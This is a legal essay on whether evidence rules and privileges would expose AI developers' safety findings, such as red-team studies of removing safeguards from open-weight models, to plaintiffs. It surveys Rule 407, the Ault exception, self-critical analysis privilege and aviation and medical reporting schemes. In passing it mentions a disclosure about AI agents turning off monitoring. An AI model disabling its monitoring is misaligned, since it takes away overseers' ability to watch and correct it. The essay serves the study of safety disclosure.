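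The rule began in an English railway case of 1869. The judge, Baron Bramwell, rejected the idea that people must have been foolish in the past simply because "the world gets wiser as it gets older". American courts were divided at first. In 1883 Minnesota's supreme court reasoned that the most careful people are the most likely to add safeguards after an unexpected accident, so treating the safeguards as an admission of fault would be unfair and would give people a reason to stay negligent. The US Supreme Court agreed in 1892, in a case about a sawmill owner who altered the machinery after a pulley fell on someone. Congress included the rule in the Federal Rules of Evidence in 1975.

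The rule has two justifications. A fix is weak evidence of earlier carelessness, and people might delay fixing things if a court could hold the fix against them. *Who Knew?* (Boyko and Vacca, 2007) reports that the committee that drafted the federal rule found the second reason more persuasive. The committee accepted that the first would not justify the rule by itself, because a jury can still reasonably infer carelessness from a repair.

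The 1975 rule mentioned only negligence and culpable conduct. Strict product liability requires proof of neither, and as these claims became common, federal courts disagreed about whether the rule covered them. A 1997 amendment settled the question by adding product defects and missing warnings to the rule. It also clarified that the rule covers only measures taken after the injury, which is important for AI.

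### California's exception

Unlike the federal rule, California's rule allows evidence of later safety fixes in strict liability claims over product defects. In *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974), the plaintiff blamed an accident on a vehicle's aluminium gearbox. The manufacturer later switched to malleable iron, and the California Supreme Court allowed the jury to hear about the switch. Section 1151 of the state's Evidence Code bars such evidence only when it is used to prove negligence or culpable conduct, and the court held that a strict liability claim involves neither. The court also thought it unrealistic that a mass producer would risk more lawsuits and bad publicity by leaving a dangerous product unchanged just to keep one improvement from a jury.

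The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed in *Kelly v. Crown Equipment* (1992), quoting another court's view that "people are loath to take actions which increase the risk of losing a lawsuit", whatever the legal theory. The states remain divided. Minnesota rejected *Ault*, according to its Legislature's published commentary on the state's rule, while the Hawaii State Legislature's *Rule 407 Subsequent remedial measures* (1980) expressly lets plaintiffs use later fixes to prove a dangerous defect. New York courts distinguish manufacturing flaws from design flaws, which they treat more like negligence, as their *Subsequent Remedial Measure* explains.

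*Ault* matters for AI because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California. Federal courts generally apply Rule 407 even to state-law claims, so whether a jury hears about a safer model can depend on which court tries the case. A company sued in another state's courts can often move the case to federal court because the two sides come from different states, but it generally cannot do so on that ground when sued in its home state's courts. A plaintiff who sues OpenAI in a California court can therefore usually keep the case there and rely on *Ault*.

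The exception would probably not help the hospital patient much. *Ault* covers strict liability claims, and the patient will probably have to rely on a negligence claim because OpenAI gave the weights away. Section 1151 would then keep the later fix out of evidence. Someone injured by a chatbot that OpenAI sells by subscription has a better chance of using *Ault*.

### A finding is usually not a fix

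Boyko and Vacca found that a slim majority of jurisdictions admit reports written after accidents, even though they exclude the repairs that follow. Most courts that have considered such reports have reasoned that a test result does not make anyone safer until somebody acts on it. In *Brazos River Authority v. GE Ionics* (2006), for example, the Fifth Circuit reasoned that only the changes resulting from an investigation can make an accident less likely, not the investigation itself. The First Circuit admitted stress tests that a party ran after an accident.

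A federal court in Illinois went further in litigation over a flood in Chicago. According to the law firm Goldberg Segalla, it held in 1995 that a party's own analysis is admissible even if the party then makes repairs because of what happened. The firm cites the California Supreme Court's decision in *Fox v. Kramer* (2000) for the same general approach. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, also declined to treat a report dated one day after an air crash in Bali as a remedial measure. AI developers headquartered in California can therefore expect their analyses of past incidents to reach juries.

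A minority of courts exclude investigations from evidence, reasoning that a company that fears its own report may never learn what it needs to fix. Boyko and Vacca cite the highest court in Massachusetts, which took this position in 1988. In 2014 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas excluded both a post-accident investigation and a safety alert by the energy company Chesapeake. Of these examples, the alert is probably the closest to a published AI finding, because it was meant to warn people of a danger. But the judge gave the reasons in a telephone hearing and the written order is brief, so other courts have little to follow.

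The Texas Rules of Evidence are especially harsh on a manufacturer that tells a purchaser about a defect in writing, because they make the notice admissible to prove the defect. If a court treats AI software as a product, a developer's written notice to paying customers about a failing safeguard could be admissible under this rule. A research paper addressed to the public is probably not a notice to a purchaser, but a plaintiff could still offer it as the company's own statement.

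### Fixes for an injury nobody has reported

AI developers update their models so often that many improvements will follow an injury the company has not heard about. Boyko and Vacca found that courts disagree on how to handle this situation.

In an Oregon case, a two-year-old slipped into a hot spring and was burned. Four months later the owner replaced signs reading "HOT WATER" with more detailed warnings, and learned of the accident two months after that. Oregon's supreme court let the jury see the new signs, because the owner could not have put them up in response to an accident it did not know about. Iowa's supreme court reached the opposite result in the case of a surgeon who began warning patients about HIV in donated blood before learning that an earlier patient had caught the virus from a transfusion. The court thought the rule should protect people who improve safety as soon as they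 see the need, whether or not they know someone has been hurt.

Arizona's supreme court gave another reason for the rule in 2010, which is that people may also hesitate to make repairs because of claims by victims they have not yet heard of. Carolina Academic Press's textbook chapter *§ 13.02 Rationale* discusses this point. It seems right for AI, since a company with a billion users can be fairly sure that somebody has had a bad experience, even if nobody has complained.

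Courts disagree about whether the rule covers fixes made for reasons unrelated to the plaintiff's injury. In *Limiting Limited Liability*, McQuillan (2023) compares two medical device cases. The Seventh Circuit excluded evidence of a new label on a cooling device and called the manufacturer's motive irrelevant. A federal judge in Ohio required some causal connection between the injury and the later change, because otherwise even a change made ten years afterwards could be excluded. McQuillan prefers the Ohio approach. It would leave routine AI updates largely unprotected, since a developer that releases a new model every two months seldom does so because of one person's injury.

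Boyko and Vacca favour reading the rule literally, which already excludes evidence of any fix made after the injury. They also propose extending it to fixes made at any time after the danger came into existence. If a manufacturer sold an unguarded machine in January and added a guard in March, the present rule would not exclude evidence of the guard from a case about an injury in June, but their version would.

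### Four things an AI developer might do

The rule does not exclude the gpt-oss study, because OpenAI published it before any attacker could have used the model. The same would be true if OpenAI had published it a week before the attack. The official commentary reproduced in Justia's *Rule 407* says the rule does not cover changes made before the injury, even if they came after the product was designed or made. A fix made before the injury is also admissible, but Boyko and Vacca expect jurors to see it as a sign of care. A finding that leads to no fix lacks that advantage.

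A paper published after a misuse is harder to classify, because it may combine analysis with repairs. For example, the GPT-5 system card, which Adam Raine's parents cited, reported how poorly the older GPT-4o handled longer conversations about self-harm, which OpenAI had begun testing. The new test looks like a remedial measure, since running it earlier might have led OpenAI to improve the older model, but GPT-4o's score looks like an analysis of the old product, which most courts would admit. A judge could find it very difficult to admit the score without also admitting the test.

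Whether section 1151 excludes evidence also depends on what the evidence is used to prove. The section is unlikely to exclude OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure about agents turning off monitoring if California uses it to show that a danger continues, and not to prove fault for the July attack.

The rule most clearly excludes a safer next version. The patient cannot use it to prove negligence, and in most federal courts cannot use it to prove a defect either. A California court would admit it under *Ault* if the court allowed a strict liability claim, and any court would admit it if OpenAI denied that a safer version was feasible. A system card released with the new version may still contain admissible findings about the old one, so the company can keep the new version out of evidence and still lose much of the benefit of excluding it.

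The rule usually doesn't cover fixes made by someone other than the defendant. If the website hosting gpt-oss removed altered copies after the attack, most courts would let the patient use the removal as evidence, because the rule exists to encourage defendants to make repairs and the website is not a defendant. Courts have also admitted evidence of fixes that the government ordered, because a company that must act does not need encouragement. A developer that changes its model only because a regulator requires it may therefore lose the protection it would have had for acting voluntarily.

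Finally, OpenAI might respond to the attack by deciding never again to release the weights of a model with strong hacking skills. The rule should cover this decision, because courts have applied it to changes in company policy, and adopting the policy earlier would have kept the attacker from getting gpt-oss. But if an executive testified that OpenAI had no workable alternative to releasing the weights, the patient's lawyer could use the new policy to show that it had one.

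The new policy would not affect the copies of gpt-oss that people already have. OpenAI's most useful response to those may be to tell hospitals and other likely targets what an altered copy can do. The rule would probably keep the warning out of evidence, because a warning is a recognised remedial measure, but most courts would probably admit the test results behind it.

### Extending the protection to candid findings

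The best argument for a broader rule is that if fear of lawsuits justifies excluding repairs from evidence, it could also justify excluding publications that prevent injuries. After an open release, information is one of the few precautions a developer has left. A rule that excludes a manufacturer's new warning label, but not the research that would make a developer's warning useful, seems to reward vague warnings over specific ones. Publishing a weakness can also help others who have no connection with the developer, including rival companies with the same flaw.

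The main difficulty is that a finding proves much more than a repair does. Bramwell argued that a later improvement is weak evidence of what the defendant knew before the accident. A test run before the accident can prove what the defendant knew, which is often the point in dispute. In the Pinto case, Rule 407 might have kept out evidence of a safer fuel tank that Ford introduced after the crash, but a rule protecting findings could have kept out Ford's crash tests, which showed that the company knew about the danger when it sold the car.

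Rule 407 is also fair to plaintiffs partly because it has exceptions. If a defendant denies that a precaution was feasible, the plaintiff can use the later fix to prove that it was. An equivalent exception for findings would admit a safety paper whenever the developer denied that it could have foreseen the misuse, which most developers would want to do. A developer that conceded the point to keep the paper out of evidence would give the plaintiff most of what the paper was supposed to prove.

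A compromise would exclude the published paper but let plaintiffs use the internal tests behind it. This would remove any extra penalty for publishing, but the saving would be small. In the invented example used earlier, publishing costs the company $6.0 million. If plaintiffs still obtained the tests 70 percent of the time, and won 60 percent of cases with them and 40 percent without, the expected cost would be

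$10 million × (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) = $5.4 million.

That is still well above the $4.0 million cost of not studying the weakness. Even $5.4 million is probably an underestimate, because the paper would tell the plaintiff's lawyers which tests to ask for. Keeping the tests themselves from plaintiffs would save the company more, which is why some people favour a privilege for confidential reviews or a bar on using AI disclosures as evidence (discussed in later sections). But victims would also lose more evidence.

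### Does the rule change what companies do?

Dan Kahan's 2010 article on the economics of the rule, which McQuillan quotes, described the concern that "fear of enhanced liability" could deter a defendant from taking socially desirable precautions. It is very uncertain whether that fear has this effect. In *D.L. v. Huebner* (1983), Wisconsin's supreme court found no empirical evidence that people know about the rule or act differently because of it. The court thought most people would rather fix a danger than face lawsuits from everyone it injured later.

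Harvard's *The Exploding Pinto*, a set of teaching materials on evidence law, makes the same criticism but adds that the sceptics have no better data than the rule's supporters. Carver's *Subsequent Remedial Measures* (2000) uses an economic model to argue that excluding later fixes has benefits. The model can explain why a company might respond to the rule, but we would need evidence about real companies to know how many do.

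AI developers' behavior also gives reason to doubt that Rule 407 influences them much. A company that offers the same model across the country has to expect some product liability claims in California, where *Ault* applies, so it has to allow for the possibility that a jury might hear about its next version. Yet developers keep releasing new versions with better safeguards, presumably because they would otherwise lose customers and face more lawsuits.

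These doubts apply only partly to publishing findings. Huebner argues that a company will fix a danger anyway because leaving it alone is expensive. But a developer of a closed model can fix a weakness without telling anyone, avoiding both later injuries and an embarrassing paper. It has much less reason of its own to publish, so legal protection could make more difference to publication than to repairs. Large developers also have lawyers who know the rules of evidence, so ignorance of the law is a weaker reason to expect no effect on them than on the owner of a steep staircase.

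## Privileges for internal safety reviews

Rule 407 limits what a jury hears about a later fix, but a plaintiff's lawyers can still read about the fix in discovery. A privilege is stronger because it lets a company withhold a document. Companies have tried to protect safety reviews with two privileges. The self-critical analysis privilege would cover an organisation's confidential review of its own failings, but many courts reject it and the rest apply it narrowly. Attorney-client privilege is much better established, and companies try to use it by putting lawyers in charge of the testing. Both depend on confidentiality, so a company that publishes a finding usually loses the protection.

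### A hospital's staff meetings

The first case to recognise the self-critical analysis privilege was *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital, Inc.* (1970), a malpractice suit in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia over Frank Bredice's death at the Washington hospital in December 1966. The plaintiff asked for the minutes of every hospital committee that had discussed the death, and the judge refused.

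The hospital's doctors held these meetings because the body that accredited American hospitals expected staff to review deaths, complications and mistaken diagnoses at least once a month. Everyone involved understood that the discussions were confidential. The judge reasoned that doctors could not criticise each other's work constructively if their suggestions might become accusations in a malpractice suit, and that patient care would suffer. The doctors were also reviewing treatment that was already over, and the judge thought that their later opinions about it were not relevant to the case. A plaintiff who showed exceptional need could still get the minutes.

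The judge had heard testimony from one doctor, but the opinion cites no evidence that doctors had become less candid where courts did order disclosure. Over the next two decades, other judges extended the privilege to companies' reviews of their hiring practices, railway accident investigations and assessments of product safety. (Statutes that protect medical reviews are a separate matter, covered in the next section.)

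### The four-part test

In December 1988 Kevin Dowling, first mate of a cruise ship in Hawaii, slipped on the deck and seriously injured his back. He blamed oil leaking from a fitting that guides the mooring lines. The minutes of the ship's safety committee mentioned the leak, but the company gave him only heavily redacted extracts from four meetings. The captain and chief mate refused to say who had known about the leak. A jury found that the company had not been negligent.

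An appeal court threw out that verdict in the Ninth Circuit's *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992). It listed four conditions that a document would have to meet:

1. It results from a critical self-analysis by the party that wants to protect it.
2. The public has a strong interest in keeping this type of information flowing.
3. Less of this information would flow if courts allowed discovery.
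4. Its authors expected it to stay confidential, and it has stayed confidential.

Many courts now use this list, although the Ninth Circuit never decided that the privilege exists. It held that even if it does, it does not cover voluntary, routine safety reviews carried out before an accident. Companies have good reasons to do these reviews without the privilege, mainly to avoid lawsuits and a reputation for being unsafe. The judges noted that carmakers kept testing their cars even after Ford's internal documents had cost it so much in *Grimshaw*. They also doubted that such reviews are usually secret, because information about hazards on a ship is of little use if nobody is told.

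The judges were also concerned about victims. If manufacturers could withhold their safety reviews, plaintiffs would find it extremely hard to prove the malice required for punitive damages. They would also struggle to show that a company had hidden a danger, as people were then accusing cigarette makers of doing.

The court was more sympathetic to investigations that follow an accident. It thought people would be less frank about the causes of an accident if the victim's lawyers could read what they wrote, and noted that Rule 407 also protects only what a company does afterwards. This distinction suits AI badly because the best time to find out how easily someone can remove a model's safeguards is before release, when the developer can still keep the weights private.

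### Where the courts stand

By the time of *Dowling*, the Supreme Court had already made new privileges harder to get. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), it refused to let a university withhold peer reviews from a federal agency that was investigating discrimination in a tenure decision. The university's supporters had argued that reviewers would be less candid without secrecy. Some judges have concluded that the Supreme Court implicitly rejected the reasoning behind the self-critical analysis privilege too. Others still apply the privilege when public safety is at stake, so its status depends on the court:

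- The Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, observed in *Union Pacific v. Mower* (2000) that it had not recognised the privilege.
- California's state courts cannot create privileges, because the state's Evidence Code leaves that to the legislature. Lexplug's *Cloud v. Superior Court* summarises a case in which a court refused on this ground to protect a company's affirmative action plans.
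- The Illinois Supreme Court declined to create the privilege in 2015, in a case about a child welfare agency's review of its own services. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *Different Standards for Self-Critical Analysis Privilege* lists Indiana and Rhode Island as other states that refuse to adopt it without legislation.
- The federal trial court in Washington, where the privilege began, has limited it to reviews that follow an accident and form part of a report the government requires.
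- In 2000 a federal court in Illinois let American Airlines withhold confidential safety reports, as Foley & Lardner's *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?* describes. The people asking for them were suing over employment, not an accident.
- In March 2026 a federal court in New York rejected the city's attempt to withhold a report on a man's suicide in custody. The city had claimed the privilege too late. McGuireWoods' *New York City's "Peer Review" Privilege and Alligators in the Sewers* concludes that such privileges survive only in very narrow areas, mostly medical.

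The most useful recent success for companies is *In re Block Island Fishing, Inc.* (2018), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts. After a tanker and a lobster boat collided, the boat's owner sought the tanker owner's internal review of the accident. The judge let the tanker owner withhold its analysis but ordered it to hand over the facts and observations it had considered. The boat's owner could also ask other witnesses for their own opinions about the cause. The judge gave the tanker owner ten days to say whether it had kept the review confidential.

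Federal courts apply state privilege law to claims that arise under state law. If California law governs the hospital patient's negligence suit, OpenAI could not use the self-critical analysis privilege in state or federal court. It would also struggle to use the privilege against a government. The Ninth Circuit cites a 1980 ruling in which another appeals court refused to apply it to documents the Federal Trade Commission wanted. A state attorney general investigating an AI developer would probably rely on the same reasoning.

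### Applying the test to a red-team report

Suppose that OpenAI's staff write an internal report on how easily attackers could remove the safeguards from its next open-weight model, and that a court is willing to apply the four-part test. The report would easily meet the first condition because OpenAI's own staff wrote it. It is less clear whether an outside evaluator's report would meet that condition, and a paper by independent academics would not.

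The second condition should also be easy, because the public has an obvious interest in developers knowing how their models could help attackers.

The third is much harder. OpenAI would have to show that developers would run fewer of these tests, or run them less honestly, if plaintiffs could obtain the results. A plaintiff would reply that OpenAI published the gpt-oss study voluntarily and kept publishing embarrassing findings after several states had sued it. OpenAI might answer that it chose to release those findings, and that nobody outside the company knows which tests it decided not to run.

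The published gpt-oss study fails the fourth condition. OpenAI could have a better claim for unpublished drafts and staff discussions, especially since it made METR sign a nondisclosure agreement. But a judge might decide that a document shared with an outside reviewer had not stayed confidential.

Even a report that met all four conditions would not be privileged under *Dowling* if the court considered it a routine review done before any accident. OpenAI would have a stronger claim to privilege for an investigation into the hospital attack. If a court granted the privilege, it would protect only opinions and recommendations, so the patient could still learn how often the altered model had complied with harmful requests. But OpenAI might be able to withhold an employee's written opinion that releasing the model would be reckless, and that could be the most valuable document in a claim for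 punitive damages.

### Why publication forfeits the protection

The court in *Bredice* reasoned that people speak more frankly in private, so there is no reason to protect a review once it has been published. This makes sense for a hospital, because its doctors can use what they learn to treat later patients even if the minutes stay private. A developer can likewise use a private report to repair a closed model, or to withhold the weights of a model it had planned to release openly. But a private report does not help rival developers whose models have the same weakness, or hospitals that need to prepare for an attack.

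A privilege can therefore encourage a company to study a weakness but discourage it from publishing the result. In the invented example from earlier, a perfect privilege would reduce the expected cost of withholding a bad result from $8.55 million to $4.0 million, the same as never running the test, while publishing would still cost $6.0 million. The privilege would remove the company's legal reason to avoid the test, but also its legal reason to publish.

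### Putting lawyers in charge

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients made to give or get legal advice. It can also cover experts a lawyer hires to help with that advice. Work-product protection covers documents that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. It is weaker in one respect, because the other side can obtain some of these documents by showing that it has a substantial need for them and no reasonable way to get the equivalent.

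Work-product protection rarely covers tests done before anything has gone wrong, because a lawsuit is then only a possibility. A developer that already faces dozens of suits over self-harm could argue that it expects more when it tests its next chatbot. A court might still find that the developer would have run the same tests without the threat of litigation.

Neither doctrine protects the underlying facts. The patient's lawyers may be unable to get a privileged report on whether attackers can disable a model's refusals, but they can ask an engineer that question under oath. The engineer must answer even if they learned the answer only from the report. Otherwise a company could keep any inconvenient fact out of court by telling its lawyer about it. This is of limited help to plaintiffs, because they have to know what to ask, and a witness may not remember detailed results.

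Most safety reviews have both legal and practical purposes, and courts usually protect them only if their main purpose was legal. The Ninth Circuit's *Greer v. County of San Diego* (2025) shows how much a company might be able to protect. The San Diego sheriff's department had a board that reviewed deaths in its jail and other serious incidents. Its members were four commanders and the department's chief legal adviser, and its reports went only to the adviser. A former prisoner who had been badly injured in the jail obtained reports on twelve deaths, and news organisations then asked the court to make the reports public.

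The trial judge thought the board did too much investigating and fixing for its main purpose to be legal advice. The appeal court disagreed and ordered the lawyers to return or destroy their copies of the reports. It held that advice on avoiding future liability is legal advice, and that lawyers cannot give it without finding out what happened. The majority found support for the county's claim of privilege in a critical report by California's state auditor, who had complained that the board seemed more concerned with lawsuits than with prisoners' welfare. The auditor had also found that the board changed policies, procedures or training after only six of eighteen cases.

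Judge Lucy Koh dissented in part. She noted that some of the reports did not record a lawyer attending or saying anything, and she would have required the county to black out any legal advice and release the rest.

*Greer* could help a developer that sets up a similar board to review serious misuse of its models. It is less helpful for pre-release tests, because the San Diego board met only after incidents that were very likely to lead to lawsuits. The Ninth Circuit also contrasted the board with a company audit that lawyers had no input into and received two months after it was finished. The gpt-oss study would be hard to protect under *Greer* even if OpenAI had kept it secret, because OpenAI used it to decide whether to release the model, which is mainly a business decision.

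### Advice to AI developers

Some lawyers now offer to run AI tests themselves. DLA Piper's *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025) describes adversarial tests built around legal requirements, and says that many of the organisations the firm sees now ask how and when to test rather than whether to.

The fullest advice on keeping such tests privileged comes from Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*. They wrote that no court had ruled on the question, but thought privilege would probably apply if a lawyer directed the testing to advise on legal compliance. A test for bias in a hiring tool fits this description well because lawyers can compare the results with discrimination law, but a general test of a model's performance does not.

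They recommend that a company keep legal tests separate from ordinary ones and assign a different team to each. An outside law firm should run the legal tests or hire the experts who do. The reports should connect each finding to a legal risk, and the company should show the results only to employees who need them to deal with those risks.

Eichen and colleagues write that the safest course is to disclose nothing from the testing to regulators or the public, or to keep any disclosure as "minimal and high-level as possible". Publishing a summary can waive privilege for the full report and related documents. A court is more likely to order the rest disclosed if the company released only favorable findings, gave a lot of detail or was trying to gain an advantage.

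A developer that relies on privilege may have to give up some of its best evidence for showing a jury that it was careful. If the safety results that OpenAI cited against the Raine family had come from a privileged test, the family could have argued that OpenAI must hand over the rest.

Separating the two kinds of test also lets a company publish the ordinary tests in a system card and have its lawyers handle those that raise the most worrying questions and are most likely to embarrass it.

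### The Capital One report

A court may order disclosure even when a company has carefully followed its lawyers' advice. In 2019 a hacker stole the personal data of 100 million Capital One customers. The day after the bank discovered the theft, it hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and together they hired the security company Mandiant to investigate under the law firm's direction. Mandiant's report explained how the defences had failed and what the bank should fix. Mandiant sent it first to the law firm, which passed it to the bank's legal department, its board and some of its technical staff.

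Customers sued Capital One after a data breach, and in 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give them Mandiant's report on the breach. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, explain that the bank could not show that Mandiant would have written a substantially different report if nobody had expected a lawsuit. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant before the breach, and dozens of its employees had received the report. Both facts suggested that the bank wanted the investigation for ordinary business reasons.

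AI developers would often have the same difficulty. They need to know how their models fail to improve them and decide whether to release them, so they would want most of their tests even if nobody could sue. The more widely a developer shares the results with engineers who can fix the problem, the weaker its claim to privilege.

### How lawyers changed cybersecurity investigations

The customers in that case got their report, but the ruling also made later reports less likely to be written. Schwarcz and colleagues found this by interviewing 69 people between 2020 and 2022, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes. One researcher took notes instead of recording, because people had been uncomfortable with being recorded. The researchers then sent a summary of their conclusions to everyone they had interviewed and asked for corrections.

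None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases. A lawyer who used to get written reports in about three-quarters of cases said that at least three-quarters had none after the Capital One ruling.

When lawyers did allow a report, they often edited it heavily. One former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want the report to say that a particular server was vulnerable. Several lawyers kept out recommendations because a plaintiff could later point to any that the company had ignored. Lawyers were also less willing to ask for a report when a company's security had been very poor, even though such companies had the most to learn from one.

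Some lawyers thought it was enough to explain the findings aloud, but the investigators mostly disagreed. One gave the example of a company that needs to block 7,000 internet addresses, which is too many to read out over the phone. Staff also leave, and those who remain find it harder to ask for a security budget without a document to support them.

The researchers acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is or what caused it. Investigators also have a commercial interest in written reports, and the study did not include companies' own general counsels. Still, many of the lawyers openly described practices that made their clients' records worse, which is fairly strong evidence that the practices are real.

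The protection may not have been worth much. Schwarcz and colleagues cite studies showing that most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit, and they suspect that some law firms stress privilege partly to keep control of a profitable business. Their study also casts doubt on separate legal and business tests, a model Eichen and colleagues take from the retailer Target. Target kept its lawyers' investigation of a 2013 breach privileged, but it ran a második investigation because the payment card industry required one. None of the lawyers in the study ran two investigations mainly to protect privilege, and they generally considered doing so too expensive.

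AI red teaming is closer to the security tests that companies run before a breach, where the findings are more encouraging. Courts seldom protect these tests from disclosure. When the insurer Premera Blue Cross tried to withhold audits from the two years before its 2015 breach, a court ordered it to disclose them because they were a normal part of running the business. Most of the people interviewed thought companies would continue to test anyway, because preventing a breach matters much more than avoiding an awkward document.

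Lawyers changed how companies wrote up the results. Some removed dramatic language and unrealistic deadlines. One received an alarming assessment and told the security company to leave it as a draft. If AI developers behave in the same way, weak privilege will mainly lead to milder reports rather than fewer tests. A milder report could still cause harm if a manager read it and decided that a serious weakness could wait.

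### Insurers and the missing reports

Insurers need good accounts of past incidents to set prices and advise customers, but many cyber insurers have struggled to get them. To help AI insurers avoid the cyber market's mistakes, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim, and that the industry build a shared database of incidents.

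Lawyers for an AI developer would have the same reasons to withhold written findings from an insurer as lawyers for a hacked company. Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers often refused to give such findings to cyber insurers for fear of waiving privilege, although no court had squarely decided whether sharing them with an insurer waives it. An insurer has strong leverage because it can make payment depend on receiving a report. But once the report exists, injured people will ask for it too, so a developer that expected a large lawsuit might prefer to give up a small insurance claim.

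### Would companies do the review anyway?

The strongest argument for a privilege is that plaintiffs lose nothing when a court protects a review that the company would not otherwise have written. If a developer investigates and fixes a weakness because the review will stay secret, people who would have been injured are better off, even though they will never see the report. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts said the argument can apply even when the law requires a review, because a company can still investigate superficially.

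The cybersecurity interviews suggest that this argument is often wrong about whether companies test but partly right about how frankly they write, though some of the lawyers worried that companies without protection would avoid thorough tests. The argument is probably most persuasive for AI tests with little commercial value. A developer has to check that its chatbot works before selling it, but has much less need to find out how dangerous the model becomes after an outsider removes its safeguards. A small legal risk could therefore stop that second test.

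Schwarcz and colleagues propose a privilege for companies' responses to cyber incidents that applies whether or not a lawyer is involved, but requires the companies to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. An AI version might require a developer to publish which safeguards it tested and how often they failed, but let it keep the method and staff discussions private. The developer could then publish without forfeiting all its protection, and would not need to put lawyers in charge of its researchers.

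Deciding what to protect would be hard. A rule that protected only recommendations would have let the plaintiffs in *Grimshaw* use Ford's crash tests, but might have kept the jury from seeing the report that advised Ford to delay a fix. The Sedona Conference, a legal research group, has suggested a cybersecurity privilege that would not apply when a plaintiff had a substantial need for a document and could not get the information elsewhere. Grimshaw's lawyers might have met that standard. But a company could not be sure that its most damaging documents would stay private, so the privilege would do less to encourage frank writing.

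## Protected safety reporting in medicine, aviation and other fields

American legislators have been more willing than judges to protect candid safety reports. Since the 1970s they have protected reports from pilots, hospitals, factories and companies under cyberattack, and researchers have studied whether some of these protections work. Most cover only confidential reports to a body the reporter trusts. Protection for telling the public is much rarer, and the clearest American example is a temporary law about the year 2000 computer bug.

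### Pilots who report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's.

The US Federal Aviation Administration began inviting reports of mistakes and hazards in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports.

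Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, publish many of the reports in a searchable database, and alert the FAA to urgent hazards. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who sent it. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it waives the fine or suspension as long as the violation was unintentional, the person reported it within ten days, and the FAA had not found them in violation during the previous five years. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents.

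NASA's aviation reporting system has received more than two million reports, so people in aviation clearly trust it. The number of accidents it has prevented is much harder to determine. NASA warns that voluntary reports cannot show how common a problem is, and better aircraft, training and warning equipment also made flying safer.

The scheme protects people from a regulator, but it doesn't protect airlines from lawsuits. Airlines also run their own reporting programs with the FAA, and courts disagree about whether plaintiffs can obtain those reports. American Airlines kept its reports private in the Illinois employment case, but a federal judge ordered Comair to hand over its pilots' reports after one of its jets crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006.

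### Hospitals that share their errors

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 US hospital patients a year. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals and doctors can send analyses of errors and near misses to a patient safety organisation, a federally listed body that compares reports from many providers and advises them on prevention. These analyses are privileged in federal and state courts, so a patient who sues generally cannot obtain them.

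The privilege does not cover medical records or anything else the hospital keeps separately from its reporting system. A patient can still find out what the surgeon did, but cannot obtain the reports that the surgeon's colleagues wrote about it for the safety organisation.

Many states require hospitals to record serious incidents, and patients have fought some hospitals that put those records into the protected system and then refused to disclose them. Kentucky's supreme court ruled in *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014) that the Act did not protect reports that state law required, though it softened this position two years later. Florida's voters had given patients a constitutional right to records of adverse medical incidents, and in 2017 the state's supreme court held that the Act did not override it. An Illinois appeals court protected a hospital's incident reports in 2018. Under 2016 federal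 guidance, a document created to satisfy a separate legal duty is not privileged.

AI developers would probably have the same dispute under a similar law. California already requires large developers to publish a report on each new frontier model, and plaintiffs would argue that tests run for that report are not privileged.

The health department's inspector general reported in 2019 that 59 percent of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and that nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable. The inspector general also listed uncertainty about the legal protection as one obstacle to wider use. The hospitals' opinions are encouraging but don't establish that the Act reduced errors or made staff more honest about them.

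### Companies that share cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share technical details of attacks and weaknesses with the federal government or with each other. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), nobody can sue a private company for sharing this information in the way the Act allows. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) explains that sharing a privileged document under the Act does not waive the privilege, and that the Act limits how the government can use shared information to enforce regulations. Companies must remove personal information before sharing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). The Act also exempts the shared information from public-records laws.

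If a bank warns other banks about a weakness in widely used software, nobody can sue it over the warning. But if it fails to repair its own systems and thieves steal its customers' data, the customers can still sue over the theft. The Act would likewise give OpenAI little protection against the injured hospital patient, who is suing over the model's release, not over any sharing of test results.

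The Act may not cover findings about safeguard removal. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act does not specifically address AI. Its definitions concern threats to computer systems and the data on them, while a model's refusals are meant to protect people from what the model can do. Michael Daniel, who leads a group of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires, but that Congress should update them (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

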